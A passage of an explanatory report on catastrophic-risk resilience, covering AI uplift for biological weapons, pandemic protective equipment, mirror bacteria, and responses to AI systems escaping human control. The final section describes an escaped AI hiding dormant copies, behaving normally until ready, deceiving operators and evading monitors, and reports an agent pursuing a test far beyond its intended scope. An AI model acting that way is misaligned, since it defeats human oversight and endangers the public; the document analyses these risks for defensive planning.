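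As Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge, these costs do not show that removal is better value, because the two measures achieve different things. In the model, detection limits reversible harm, such as a payment that the bank can cancel. Removal prevents irreversible harm, which detection can't do because, by assumption, nobody can intercept the action in time.

The claim that only prevention works therefore follows largely from the assumptions. It may be right about a transfer that an agent completes in milliseconds, but it is less convincing when an attack takes weeks to prepare, since someone might notice the preparations and stop them.

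The rising cost of detection also depends on the assumption that each unit of detection has a fixed price. AI could lower that price. If it fell as fast as attackers improved, detection would cost five units in total, whatever the rate of improvement. But real attackers may improve much faster than those in the examples. AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which is a continuous growth rate of about 177% a year. The formula gives no finite cost when growth exceeds the discount rate. However, task length is only a rough proxy for an attacker's capability, and such growth cannot continue for ever.

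Nagaraj and Lee also consider partial prevention, such as making systems harder to attack without removing the dangerous option. As attackers' growth rate approaches the discount rate, the cost of partial prevention becomes negligible compared with that of detection, but only if greater capability gives attackers no new ways to cause a catastrophe. If it does give them new ways, partial prevention, like detection, remains a substantial expense.

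Removing an option completely is practical only where someone controls it and can do without it. A bank can limit what its own AI agents can do, though it may lose some useful services. Nobody has similar control over a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. In Bostrom's world of easy nukes, removal would mean getting rid of all glass or all batteries.

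## Worst-case pandemics and organisms that persist in the environment

Bostrom imagined a nuclear bomb that people could make from glass and a battery. A contagious virus comes closer to this than real nuclear weapons do, because it multiplies as it spreads and one successful team could cause a global catastrophe. So far, few people have had the skills to make such a virus, but AI could increase their number.

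### How far AI helps with biological work

Laboratory work takes practical know-how that people rarely get from books, such as recognising a spoiled sample or working out why an experiment failed. Researchers call this tacit knowledge. Many biosecurity experts used to assume that AI couldn't supply it.

Results from a 2025 test weakened that assumption. The test consists of hard questions about failed virology experiments, often with a photograph. Richard Moulange, a specialist in AI and biosecurity, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in January 2026 that human experts answered 22% of the questions in their own specialities correctly, while the best AI model of the time answered about 45% correctly. AI also helps beginners with work they can do on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as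 novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert scores. The AI models often did better on their own than the novices did using them.

AI has helped beginners less in real laboratories. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and the rest to use the internet alone. Some of the models' safety filters were switched off. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

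The AI group did somewhat better at four of the five tasks and usually got further before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore can't rule out that AI made no difference, or that it more than doubled the chance of success.

A later analysis makes the trial less reassuring. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one of the tasks. Clumsy laboratory work had looked like the main obstacle, because only 12 of the 56 people who seemed to have chosen the right materials succeeded. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41%,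 rather than 21%. The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

Moulange thinks AI helps people with medium skills most, because a complete beginner may fail even with good advice and a leading expert hardly needs it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, similarly suggests that people with some university training may gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. There is least evidence about this group, which may matter most, because no public trial seems to have measured how much AI helps them in a laboratory.

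Developers have tested experts in paper exercises. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, uses two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training produce a known weapon. Anthropic finds it hard to judge whether its models have crossed this threshold but takes precautions as if they had. A model crosses the higher threshold if it can replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon, and Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not.

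Biology experts who tested the model gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. In a separate exercise, teams of biologists used it to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell teams with plant disease specialists from teams without them. But the model presented guesses as facts and made errors of a factor of ten or more, which people without the relevant expertise tended to miss.

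The next version did better. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that teams using the model did in 16 hours what would have taken them 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for an earlier model. Even so, no team's plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These results come from Anthropic's evaluation of its own products. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that this evidence depends on labor-intensive tests.

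### From a plan to a working laboratory

Someone with a good plan for a biological weapon is still far from having one. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether novices plan biological work better with the company's new model than with an existing one. Reflection notes that such a trial does not measure participants' laboratory skill, their access to materials and equipment, or whether their plans would work.

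Automation removes some of these obstacles, but not yet most of them. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan DNA experiments and run the equipment. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare chemicals, restock supplies and fix some breakdowns, and the demonstrations did not involve living cells. In design work, GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes agents that can already run some specialised software without help. More people can therefore use the software, and experts can test many more designs.

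Some attackers would not need much help. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue from their own laboratory experience that basic skills are enough for the simplest kinds of misuse. Governments already have laboratories and trained staff, and several states probably maintain biological and chemical weapons programmes, according to a 2026 assessment by American intelligence agencies cited in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, summarizes five cases Anthropic has seen of scientists using Claude for biological research with possible weapons uses.

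Moulange puts the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1% to 2%, and expects the yearly risk to rise. Even a constant yearly risk of 1.5% would mean about a 14% chance over ten years. The estimate is an expert's guess about something that has never happened, but it is high enough that the quality of the defences matters.

### A vaccine after 100 days

Gopal and colleagues call an outbreak "Wildfire" if the disease is very deadly, spreads quickly through the air and makes people visibly ill. Everyone soon knows about the danger, unlike in a silent pandemic, but medicines take too long to arrive.

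Developing Covid-19 vaccines and delivering them to a billion people took 586 days. The G7 countries now want a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat, and the United States wants vaccines widely available to its residents within 130 days. But Omicron, a variant of the Covid-19 virus, infected about a quarter of North Americans and half of Europeans within 100 days of its discovery, so a vaccine that took 100 days would have come too late to prevent those infections.

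If a disease has infected 0.1% of people when scientists identify it, about nine more doublings will bring it to half the population. For half of all people to still be uninfected after 100 days, infections would have to double no faster than every 11 days. For the 130-day target, the limit is about 14.5 days. Covid-19 doubled every 1.6 days in China after the restrictions ended. Other measures would therefore have to slow a fast outbreak several-fold for even a vaccine developed in record time to protect most people.

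Doctors could also vaccinate people before an outbreak. Moulange mentions several vaccines in clinical trials that aim to protect against whole families of viruses, such as all types of influenza. He suggests offering them in advance to soldiers and essential workers. This would avoid the delay, but only if the attacker used a virus from one of those families.

### Workers who cannot stay at home

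Essential workers, who supply food, water and power, have to meet other people, so they are much more likely to be infected than people who can stay at home. Most have nothing better than an N95 mask, which in theory blocks 95% of particles. Gopal and colleagues cite tests in which N95 masks blocked only 79% to 90% of coronavirus particles when worn correctly and 57% to 86% when worn loosely.

Suppose an unprotected worker has a 5% chance of infection each day, and blocking 90% of particles cuts that chance by 90%. The table shows the risk over 100 working days.

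| Particles blocked | Daily risk | Risk over 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | over 99% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 39% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 5% |
| 99.99% | 0.0005% | 0.05% |

A mask that blocks 90% is very useful on any one day, but nearly two in five workers would still eventually catch the disease. If it killed 30% of those infected, as smallpox did, about 12% of the workforce would die. With 99% protection, 1.5% would die.

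Many more might reasonably refuse to come to work rather than risk bringing a deadly virus home to their families. Gopal and colleagues think this fear alone could cause a collapse, even while cases were falling. Once some households ran out of food or water, people would have to go out to find more, which would spread the disease and disrupt services further. According to Gopal and colleagues, losing the workers who make and distribute industrial fertiliser would by itself cause three billion people to starve.

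The evidence is mixed on whether essential workers would refuse to work in a severe pandemic. In a 2005 survey of 308 health department staff in Maryland, Ran Balicer and colleagues found that 46% would probably not report for duty during an influenza pandemic. Most essential workers did turn up during Covid-19, but it killed far fewer than 1% of the working-age people it infected, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what workers would do if a disease killed 30%. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population without ending its civilization, but most people then lived close to where their food grew, whereas a modern city depends on many specialists who can't be replaced quickly.

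### The RAND scenarios

Patel and colleagues studied whether physical equipment could keep the United States running until medicines arrived. They considered a silent pandemic, a fast outbreak that spreads between people, and a pathogen that multiplies and persists in the environment.

All three scenarios combine a nearly worst-case pathogen with the same cooperative public and officials who act quickly. If a defence fails even under these conditions, better leadership won't fix it, but people might still fail to properly use one that works in the scenarios.

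For the fast outbreak, they recommend enough reusable respirators for the whole essential workforce, of a type that filters the air people breathe out as well as in. They also recommend cleaning the air in every essential workplace at a rate equal to 2.5 air changes an hour. If ordinary ventilation changes the air in a room once an hour, the extra cleaning brings the total to 3.5. Virus from an infected person would then build up to about 29% (1/3.5) of its previous concentration in the room. Two people talking face to face would benefit less.

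The persistent pathogen requires much more. Patel and colleagues consider suits that enclose the whole body and shelters that pump in filtered air so that any leaks flow outwards. They recommend building and testing prototypes, and answering basic questions about how well such equipment protects people. They conclude that defences are plausible in all three scenarios, but a government could start buying equipment for the fast outbreak now, while defences against the persistent pathogen still need basic research.

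### Respirators and clean indoor air

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who led biosecurity funding at the foundation Open Philanthropy, has proposed a similar plan with four "pillars": protective equipment, clean indoor spaces, early detection and medicines developed at short notice. He told 80,000 Hours that the first measures must be simple because a country has to be able to supply them to millions of people almost at once.

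The plan compares equipment by its protection factor, which is the concentration of particles outside the mask divided by the concentration inside. A factor of 100 means 1% of particles get through.

| Equipment | Protection factor | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | under 10 | $0.05–0.10 |
| Disposable N95 mask | 10–100 | $0.50–1 |
| Reusable half-face respirator | 100–1,000 or more | $20–80 |
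| Powered respirator | about 10,000 | $600–2,500 |
| Sealed suit with its own air supply | about 1 million | $2,000–10,000 |

The reusable respirator is the plan's main choice. It has a soft rubber-like seal, and a person can wear it for six months without changing the filters. If an infected person wears one with a factor of 100, only a hundredth of the virus escapes. If the other person wears one too, only a hundredth of that gets in, so the combined factor is

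100 × 100 = 10,000

This works only if the respirator filters exhaled air. Many models release it through an unfiltered valve, so they protect the wearer but not the people nearby, and the combined factor would stay close to 100. The figures for masks may also be too high. In the tests Gopal and colleagues cite, correctly worn N95 masks blocked 79% to 90% of particles, which corresponds to a factor of only 5 to 10.

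Estimates of how many American workers need protection range from 12 to 45 million. Respirators for 40 million people at $50 each would cost $2 billion. Snyder-Beattie says they last 20 years in storage, so the cost would be $100 million a year, or about 30 cents per American. The plan also sets a cheaper goal of 30 million respirators for less than $500 million by the end of 2027. That is under $17 each, well below the usual price, though some manufacturers claim to make them for less than $5.

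The respirators also have to arrive quickly, and the plan aims to get them to most essential workers within 24 hours. If infections doubled every 1.6 days, a week's delay would mean about 20 times as many people were infected by the time the workers had protection. A large central warehouse might therefore be less useful than smaller stores at power stations and hospitals.

People need to take respirators off to eat and sleep, so the plan includes clean indoor spaces. Filters can remove particles from the air, and some kinds of ultraviolet light can kill germs in occupied rooms. Another option is glycol vapour, which theatres use in fog machines. Snyder-Beattie thinks the United States has enough glycol to treat nearly all industrial floor space and many homes around the clock.

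The most speculative part of the plan is a guide that would help ordinary people convert a building within two weeks, for example by making air filters from household insulation. The aim is to reduce the pathogens that get in by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. Hospitals achieve this with professional equipment, but it is unclear whether untrained people could do so in a frightened city. The plan includes $5 to $10 million a year to find out, and its first three pillars together are estimated to cost less than $1 billion.

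### When people take their masks off

The factor of 10,000 assumes that both people wear their respirators all the time. Suppose instead that each wears one for 90% of the time they spend together. Each person's average protection is then

1 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1) ≈ 9

The combined factor is about 84 if they take their respirators off at unrelated times, but only about 10 if they take them off at the same time, perhaps for lunch.

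| Time worn | Combined factor, unrelated breaks | Combined factor, shared breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 99% | about 2,500 | about 100 |
| 90% | about 84 | about 10 |
| 50% | about 4 | about 2 |

At these levels, a safe place to eat can matter more than a better filter.

During Covid-19, many people did not do what health officials asked. Louise Smith and colleagues analysed British surveys from March 2020 to January 2021 and found that only about 43% of people with the main symptoms fully isolated. In Bangladesh, Jason Abaluck and colleagues gave villagers free masks and repeatedly encouraged people to wear them. The share who wore a mask properly rose from 13% to 42%, which was a success for such a campaign, but most people still did not wear one properly.

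A simple model shows what this could mean in a worse pandemic. If each infected person would normally infect *R*₀ others, and a share *c* of the population has perfect protection, each infected person will infect

*R* = *R*₀ × (1 − *c*)

With *R*₀ = 6, near the upper end of estimates for smallpox, the outbreak shrinks only if more than 83% of people are protected. If only 42% are protected, each infected person infects about 3.5 others. People who wear respirators are safe, but the disease keeps spreading among the rest.

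Snyder-Beattie expects much better cooperation against a deadlier disease. He thinks Covid-19, though it killed many people, was not dangerous enough to make everyone do whatever it took to stop it. SARS, a related disease that killed roughly a tenth of the people it infected, prompted a stronger response in several Asian countries, and health workers contained it in 2003.

This is plausible, but the fear that leads people to wear respirators could also keep a power station's engineers at home. Workers would be more likely to come in if they had already tried their respirators and trusted them. A government could also concentrate on the essential workforce, since training and supplying 40 million people through their employers is easier than persuading a whole country.

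### Whether biology favours defence

Snyder-Beattie argues that defenders can win against biological attacks. In a large nuclear war, in his view, some missiles will get through however much the defender spends. A pathogen, by contrast, has to get into a person's body to do harm, and a filter stops an engineered virus as well as a natural one. He told 80,000 Hours that Norway could protect its whole population for about $50 million, or roughly $9 a person.

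Feldman and Feldman (2025), in *The U.S. Cannot Prevent Every AI Biothreat—But It Can Outpace Them*, reach the opposite conclusion because medicines are hard to make. An attacker needs only something harmful, while a defender needs a treatment that works against the disease, doesn't poison the patient and is easy to manufacture. If one candidate in ten met each requirement independently, only one in 1,000 would meet all three. AI models also have less data to learn from because companies keep many results about side effects and failed drugs private. A successful candidate must then go through trials and be produced at scale.

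Both arguments can be right, because one is about keeping pathogens out and the other is about curing people. Barriers favour the defender even if the attack costs much less than the defence. A virus might cost $1 million to make and $2 billion to defend against, but a rich country can afford to pay the $2 billion once and reuse the equipment against other viruses. Poor countries may not be able to, and the virus could keep circulating there.

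Barriers can also end an outbreak that depends on human contact, because a virus that cannot infect new people dies out. Gopal and colleagues expect that a country could eradicate such a virus locally once everyone had good enough protection. The claim that defence eventually wins is therefore reasonable for a fast virus, provided that the equipment exists beforehand and people use it. The claim is much weaker for an organism that can survive without people.

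### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that have the same parts but mirror-image shapes, like a left and a right glove. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed components and their DNA from right-handed ones. Mirror bacteria, which nobody has made, would reverse both.

Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, and break those molecules down with enzymes that fit them. Mirror molecules have the wrong shape, so the body might not detect a mirror bacterium or be able to destroy it. The bacterium could not digest most human tissue, but Snyder-Beattie explains that blood contains some nutrients with no handedness, possibly enough for it to grow. An infected person might then die much as people with severe immune disorders die of ordinary infections.

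The same mismatch could affect many animals and plants. In soil, the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and the microbes that eat bacteria could not digest it. It might then persist in dust, water, and infected trees or insects. Isolation stops a human virus because people catch it from each other, but it would not stop a bacterium that blew in through a window.

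Respirators would also protect less against an organism in soil than against one spread by infected people, who can wear them too. Only the wearer's factor of 100 would remain, and exposure would continue for years. Suppose outdoor work without protection carried a 10% daily risk of infection. A factor of 100 would reduce that to 0.1% a day, or about 31% over a year. A factor of 10,000 would reduce the yearly risk to about 0.4%, but that takes equipment costing hundreds or thousands of dollars per person.

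Antibiotics might work against some mirror bacteria, but the supply would be far too small. Snyder-Beattie estimates that all of America's production, including antibiotics for farm animals, would cover about 10% of the country's population. People would probably need antibiotics every day for the rest of their lives, so a power cut at the factory could be fatal. Nobody could treat all the crops and forests. Shelters would help only while the people inside had food, water and electricity, and somebody would have to go outside to supply these.

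In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists, including some who had hoped to create mirror cells, warned about these dangers in the journal *Science*. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling new evidence showed they would be safe, and that funders not support attempts. They did not oppose research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. In 2025, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror organisms. Scientists still disagree about which earlier stages of the research, if any, should also stop.

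Part of the disagreement is about how soon the danger could arise. Ting Zhu, a biochemist in China who builds mirror molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a living mirror bacterium was far beyond current technology, and warned against restricting useful research because of the risk. Moulange also thinks such a bacterium is at least ten years away by current estimates, but says that some leading biologists, including George Church, fear AI could shorten that time.

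It is also uncertain whether a mirror bacterium would spread as critics fear. It would find little suitable food in soil, and it could not pick up useful genes from ordinary bacteria. Diseases that infect only plants can take more than a year to cross an orchard, though insects and travellers might carry a mirror bacterium much faster. Snyder-Beattie expects at most tiny traces of it in most places. He puts the chance that a release would be catastrophic at more than 10%, but not necessarily more than 80%.

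The range is wide, but the decisive experiment would be to make the organism, and a laboratory accident could be irreversible. Tests on mirror molecules that cannot reproduce, such as checking how immune cells react to them, could narrow the range without anyone creating a living mirror cell.

### The equipment in store

Stockpiles are still designed mainly for threats that planners already know about. The United States, for instance, has enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population. That stockpile would be extremely valuable if someone released smallpox, but it would be of little use against an unrelated virus.

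When Covid-19 arrived, the US national stockpile had far too few N95 masks for essential workers. By January 2022 it had more than 750 million, and the government then gave 400 million to the public. The remaining 350 million would have supplied 40 million workers with fewer than nine masks each. Disposable masks usually expire after about five years, so any that the government bought in 2020 and 2021 and has not replaced are now reaching the end of their recommended life.

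Governments publish few details of their current stocks. None appears to have announced a reserve of reusable respirators large enough for its essential workforce, although such a reserve is the cheapest of the main recommendations for a fast outbreak. The plan's target date for the United States is the end of 2027, about a year away.

Civil defence shelters are the closest thing to a reserve against an organism that persists in the environment. Switzerland has shelter places for its whole population and Finland for most of its population, and many of the shelters have filters against biological and chemical weapons. Together, the two countries' shelters could hold about 0.2% of the world's people until the food ran out.

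## AI systems that escape human control

An AI system outside human control might study the plan for stopping it, as a human attacker can, and could make all six conditions for resilience harder to meet at once. It might act before officials had met, or behave normally until it was ready. It could easily copy itself onto thousands of computers, and responders could run out of staff and money because they would have to find and clean each one. It could also attack the backups and communications that people need for recovery. If it gained lasting control, people would not get a second chance to stop it. No known system has done all this, and whether such an untested danger deserves much planning is a separate question.

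The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 had some of these features on a small scale. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent was responsible, but at first did not know which model powered it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* explains that the agent was pursuing a cybersecurity test far beyond what researchers intended. The case is therefore weak evidence about systems that try to stay outside human control.

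Monitors in 2026 still missed much unwanted behaviour. Of 40 simulated attacks, Anthropic's monitoring missed 20 in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

### Costly recovery and impossible recovery

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (May 2026), the researcher Ross Gruetzemacher proposed a way to plan for AI systems escaping human control. He first asks whether people could regain control at all. If they could, but only at extreme cost, they need a plan to contain the system, remove it and rebuild. If they couldn't, no response plan would help, so all useful work has to happen beforehand. People might still survive in that case, but they would live indefinitely in a world they didn't control.

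Gruetzemacher divides the recoverable cases into adversarial ones, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control, and accidental ones, in which humans can lose control without any system intending it. For example, many AI agents might compete for electricity or money so quickly that they exhaust the supply before anyone can intervene. He also counts gradual disempowerment as accidental.

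Disconnecting the systems from each other may stop an accident, so Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers that people can reset quickly. But an adversary will keep working against the response, so responders should escalate in deliberate steps and keep each measure in force until they have verified that the threat is gone.

| Class of response | Against a hostile system | Against an accident |
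|---|---|---|
| 0 | Watch it more closely and isolate it, at most by shutting one data centre | Stop it with automatic switches and require human approval |
| 1 | Cut networks and deny it computing power | Order emergency shutdowns and divide national networks |
| 2 | Shut down power and production | Shut down systems in several countries and separate their infrastructure |

Companies are already building class 0 measures. Axios reports that under OpenAI's new procedure, an AI monitor alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, and they must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a switch that blocks the credentials an agent needs to work. Such measures are useful while the agent still depends on systems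 the company controls.

The best time to act against a capable system is soon after it escapes, before it has spread or secured its own computing resources. Gruetzemacher calls this the self-exfiltration window. Less capable agents can also be hard to remove once they have copied themselves widely.

Gruetzemacher suggests that a response should cause only as much damage as the incident justifies. This works well for an accident that is visibly getting worse, but a hostile system may do little harm while it prepares. Officials would then have to act on the damage they expected, perhaps with only an ambiguous warning. Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence before anyone shuts down a power grid, but admits that it may not come quickly. His framework leaves detection and verification to later work, which is a serious gap because the choice of response depends on both.

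### Removing the last copy

Containment can stop a system from doing further harm without destroying it. If people then reconnect the networks, the system may start again. It might have hidden inactive copies on household devices, set to restart once restrictions ended.

If a system has made 10,000 copies of itself and responders have an independent 99.9% chance of removing each one, their chance of removing every copy is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. To raise that chance to 99%, they would have to reduce the probability of missing each copy to about one in a million.

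A surviving copy of an escaped AI system would not necessarily cause another disaster. A large model needs a lot of computing power, so a file hidden on a phone can't do much until something runs it on more powerful hardware. People would also know what to look for the second time, but a system that had kept a record of the first attempt could learn from it too.

The safest solution is to keep some restrictions indefinitely or replace the affected computers and network equipment. Gruetzemacher thinks societies would be unlikely to accept either unless the incident had come close to an existential catastrophe. They would be tempted to reconnect once they saw no suspicious activity on the network, even though a hidden copy of the AI could still be there.

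### Three ways to stop a system everywhere

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three last resorts. He assumed that an AI system had spread, or was about to spread, around the world and threatened human survival or the US government. He considered only measures that the United States might carry out alone, quickly and with global effect.

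**Electromagnetic pulses.** Nuclear explosions high above the Earth can produce pulses that damage electronics. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses would take about 150 detonations. Even then, buildings might shield many computers, including those in data centres. The pulses could cripple the electricity supply that people need to survive, and other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate.

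Shutting down the internet to contain an escaped AI system would be difficult because the internet has no central off switch. It has more than 1,000 places where networks exchange traffic, more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, and private and satellite links. Disrupting the busiest connections could slow the system's spread, but a capable system might find other routes. People would also have to organise the AI system's removal without using the internet.

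Other AI systems might help contain an escaped one. Some might compete with it for computing power, and others might find and delete its copies. Those that delete copies could use whole data centres, while the escaped system might have to steal its computing power. But they might need so much independence to succeed that people could lose control of them as well.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution, so preventing the situation is most important. He presents the analysis as preliminary, and his pessimism applies to one country acting late and on a global scale. Local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, might work if people found the system early, but he deliberately left them out. Gruetzemacher points out that responders can disrupt an AI system without completely shutting down the internet.

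### Officials who don't know whom they are fighting

In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) tested how people might make these decisions. They ran the same two-hour exercise four times with different groups, which included researchers and current and former US officials. Participants played the president's senior security advisers after a fictional cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and spread around the world.

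Before participants knew who the attacker was, they disagreed about what to do, because the best response depended on who was responsible. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for further Chinese action, perhaps around Taiwan. If an AI system had escaped, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both at once. Participants found some measures that made sense in either case, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

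Participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the agents had spread so far. They doubted the government could shut down the right machines, many of which belonged to private companies or came from abroad. They wanted physical shutdown switches, backup communications and a detailed plan in place before any crisis.

An exercise can reveal missing plans, but it can't measure how often a response would succeed. The scenario also began after the agents had spread. Earlier detection could make the problem much easier, but RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that containment may fail if AI systems gain control of significant resources first.

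### Making an impossible recovery possible

Gruetzemacher argues that preparation can turn some impossible cases into extremely costly ones. If engineers can make a superintelligent system depend on things that no amount of intelligence can change, they don't have to outsmart it. For instance, robots could stop working unless they regularly received a cryptographic code from human-controlled equipment. Power stations could keep physical shutdown controls that nobody can override through a network.

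The aim is to close the routes that would reliably give an AI system control, leaving only risky ones. A plan that needs many human helpers, like a coup, could fail if one of them reported it. A cautious system might then wait or give up. But Gruetzemacher notes that a system that expects its developers to replace it soon may take the risk anyway.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* points out that hardening, if it worked, could also stop a hostile state or a company from using an obedient superintelligence to seize power. Even open-weight models would no longer pose an existential risk if the defences could stop whatever those models tried to do.

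That standard is very demanding, because engineers would have to find every route to irreversible control, and a secure power station would not compensate for an insecure weapons factory. Gruetzemacher proposes asking many experts to list the conditions that must hold, but does not know which organisation could manage a project that large. Some protections would need worldwide adoption. Physical controls also depend on the people operating them, whom an AI system might deceive or persuade.

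Gruetzemacher says resilience is politically easier than slowing AI development. This is plausible for measures that are also useful in other disasters, such as emergency food stores or manual controls at a power station, but less so for compulsory controls on every advanced robot. A 2024 CNAS proposal for AI chips that need a valid licence to operate has a similar difficulty. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist, but they would need better protection against tampering, and countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate.

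### Surviving the emergency shutdown

Some responses to an escaped AI system could themselves cause a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends a second kind of resilience, which would let people survive their own emergency shutdowns. Leaders are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they expect the harm to be manageable, and a hostile system then has more reason to believe that they will.

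Suppose an AI system has a probability *p* of causing a loss *L* if nobody acts. A shutdown has a probability *s* of preventing that loss, but does harm *C* whether or not it works. The shutdown reduces the expected total loss if

*p* > *C* / (*s* × *L*)

If an AI system might kill a billion people, and a shutdown would kill 10 million and work half the time, the shutdown reduces expected deaths only when the chance of that catastrophe is above 2%. If preparation reduces the deaths from the shutdown to one million, the threshold falls to 0.2%. If the shutdown still kills 10 million but has only a 5% chance of working, the threshold rises to 20%.

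Leaders would find this rule very hard to follow because, at a 2% threshold, 98% of the shutdowns they ordered would be unnecessary, and each would kill 10 million people. Preparation reduces the harm from a mistaken shutdown, but leaders still need better evidence about the threat.

A long shutdown would be much worse than the outages most people have experienced. In July 2022, a failure at the Canadian company Rogers cut off more than 12 million customers for about a day. Debit payments failed across the country, and some people couldn't reach emergency services. If networks stayed down for weeks, shops would struggle to reorder food even with farms and lorries unharmed. Medicines might stay in a warehouse because staff had no quick way to find out which hospitals needed them.

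Losing power would also stop many water pumps, refrigerators and heating systems. Hurricane Maria destroyed Puerto Rico's electricity network in September 2017, and some residents waited almost a year for power. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths by the following February, about one for every 1,100 residents. At that rate, about 300,000 people would die in the United States. Some of the storm's deaths in Puerto Rico were unrelated to the power loss, but the island also received food, fuel and generators from outside, and nobody could send comparable help in a worldwide shutdown.

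Of the ways to shut down an escaped AI system, Gruetzemacher expects shutting data centres to do the least collateral damage and cutting power to do the most. Governments could prepare by storing food near cities, keeping manual controls for water systems, and giving hospitals enough fuel and medicine to last weeks. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but Gruetzemacher says no state has acted on their findings.

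These preparations would save lives in other emergencies too, but they would not guarantee that people could defeat an AI system. An inactive copy of the system doesn't need food or water, so it could outlast a population running out of both. A shutdown has to give people enough time and means to remove the system, or they may suffer the harm of the shutdown and face the same threat when they turn the power back on.

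### Whether AI could kill everyone

RAND also studied whether an AI system could cause human extinction if that were its goal. Vermeer describes the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American). His team first hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change.

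Nuclear weapons probably could not kill everyone, even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The team considered disease a more plausible cause of extinction. A single pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave enough survivors for the species to recover, but the team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably approach 100% lethality. To cause extinction, an AI system would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.

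Ordinary climate change would also leave some places habitable. But some industrial gases warm the planet far more per tonne than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. An AI system would have to produce this enormous quantity without anyone stopping it.

The team concluded that a system could cause extinction only if it had that goal, controlled the necessary physical systems, could both persuade people to help and hide its actions for long enough, and could keep operating after the people who maintained it were gone. Defenders could therefore try to deny it any one of these. Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving disease surveillance, along with AI safety research.

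Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that a system with lasting control would not have to hurry. It could try one method after another or force some people to kill others, so the difficulty of killing everyone in a single attack is less reassuring. But the paper assumes that people have already lost control permanently, while RAND's four requirements include much of what a system would need to get that far.

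The study also leaves out a permanent loss of control in which people survive, which would be an existential catastrophe too.

### The argument over AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, describes how such a loss of control might happen. In its pessimistic ending, a superintelligent system wins the trust of the US government. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and machines then kill the survivors.

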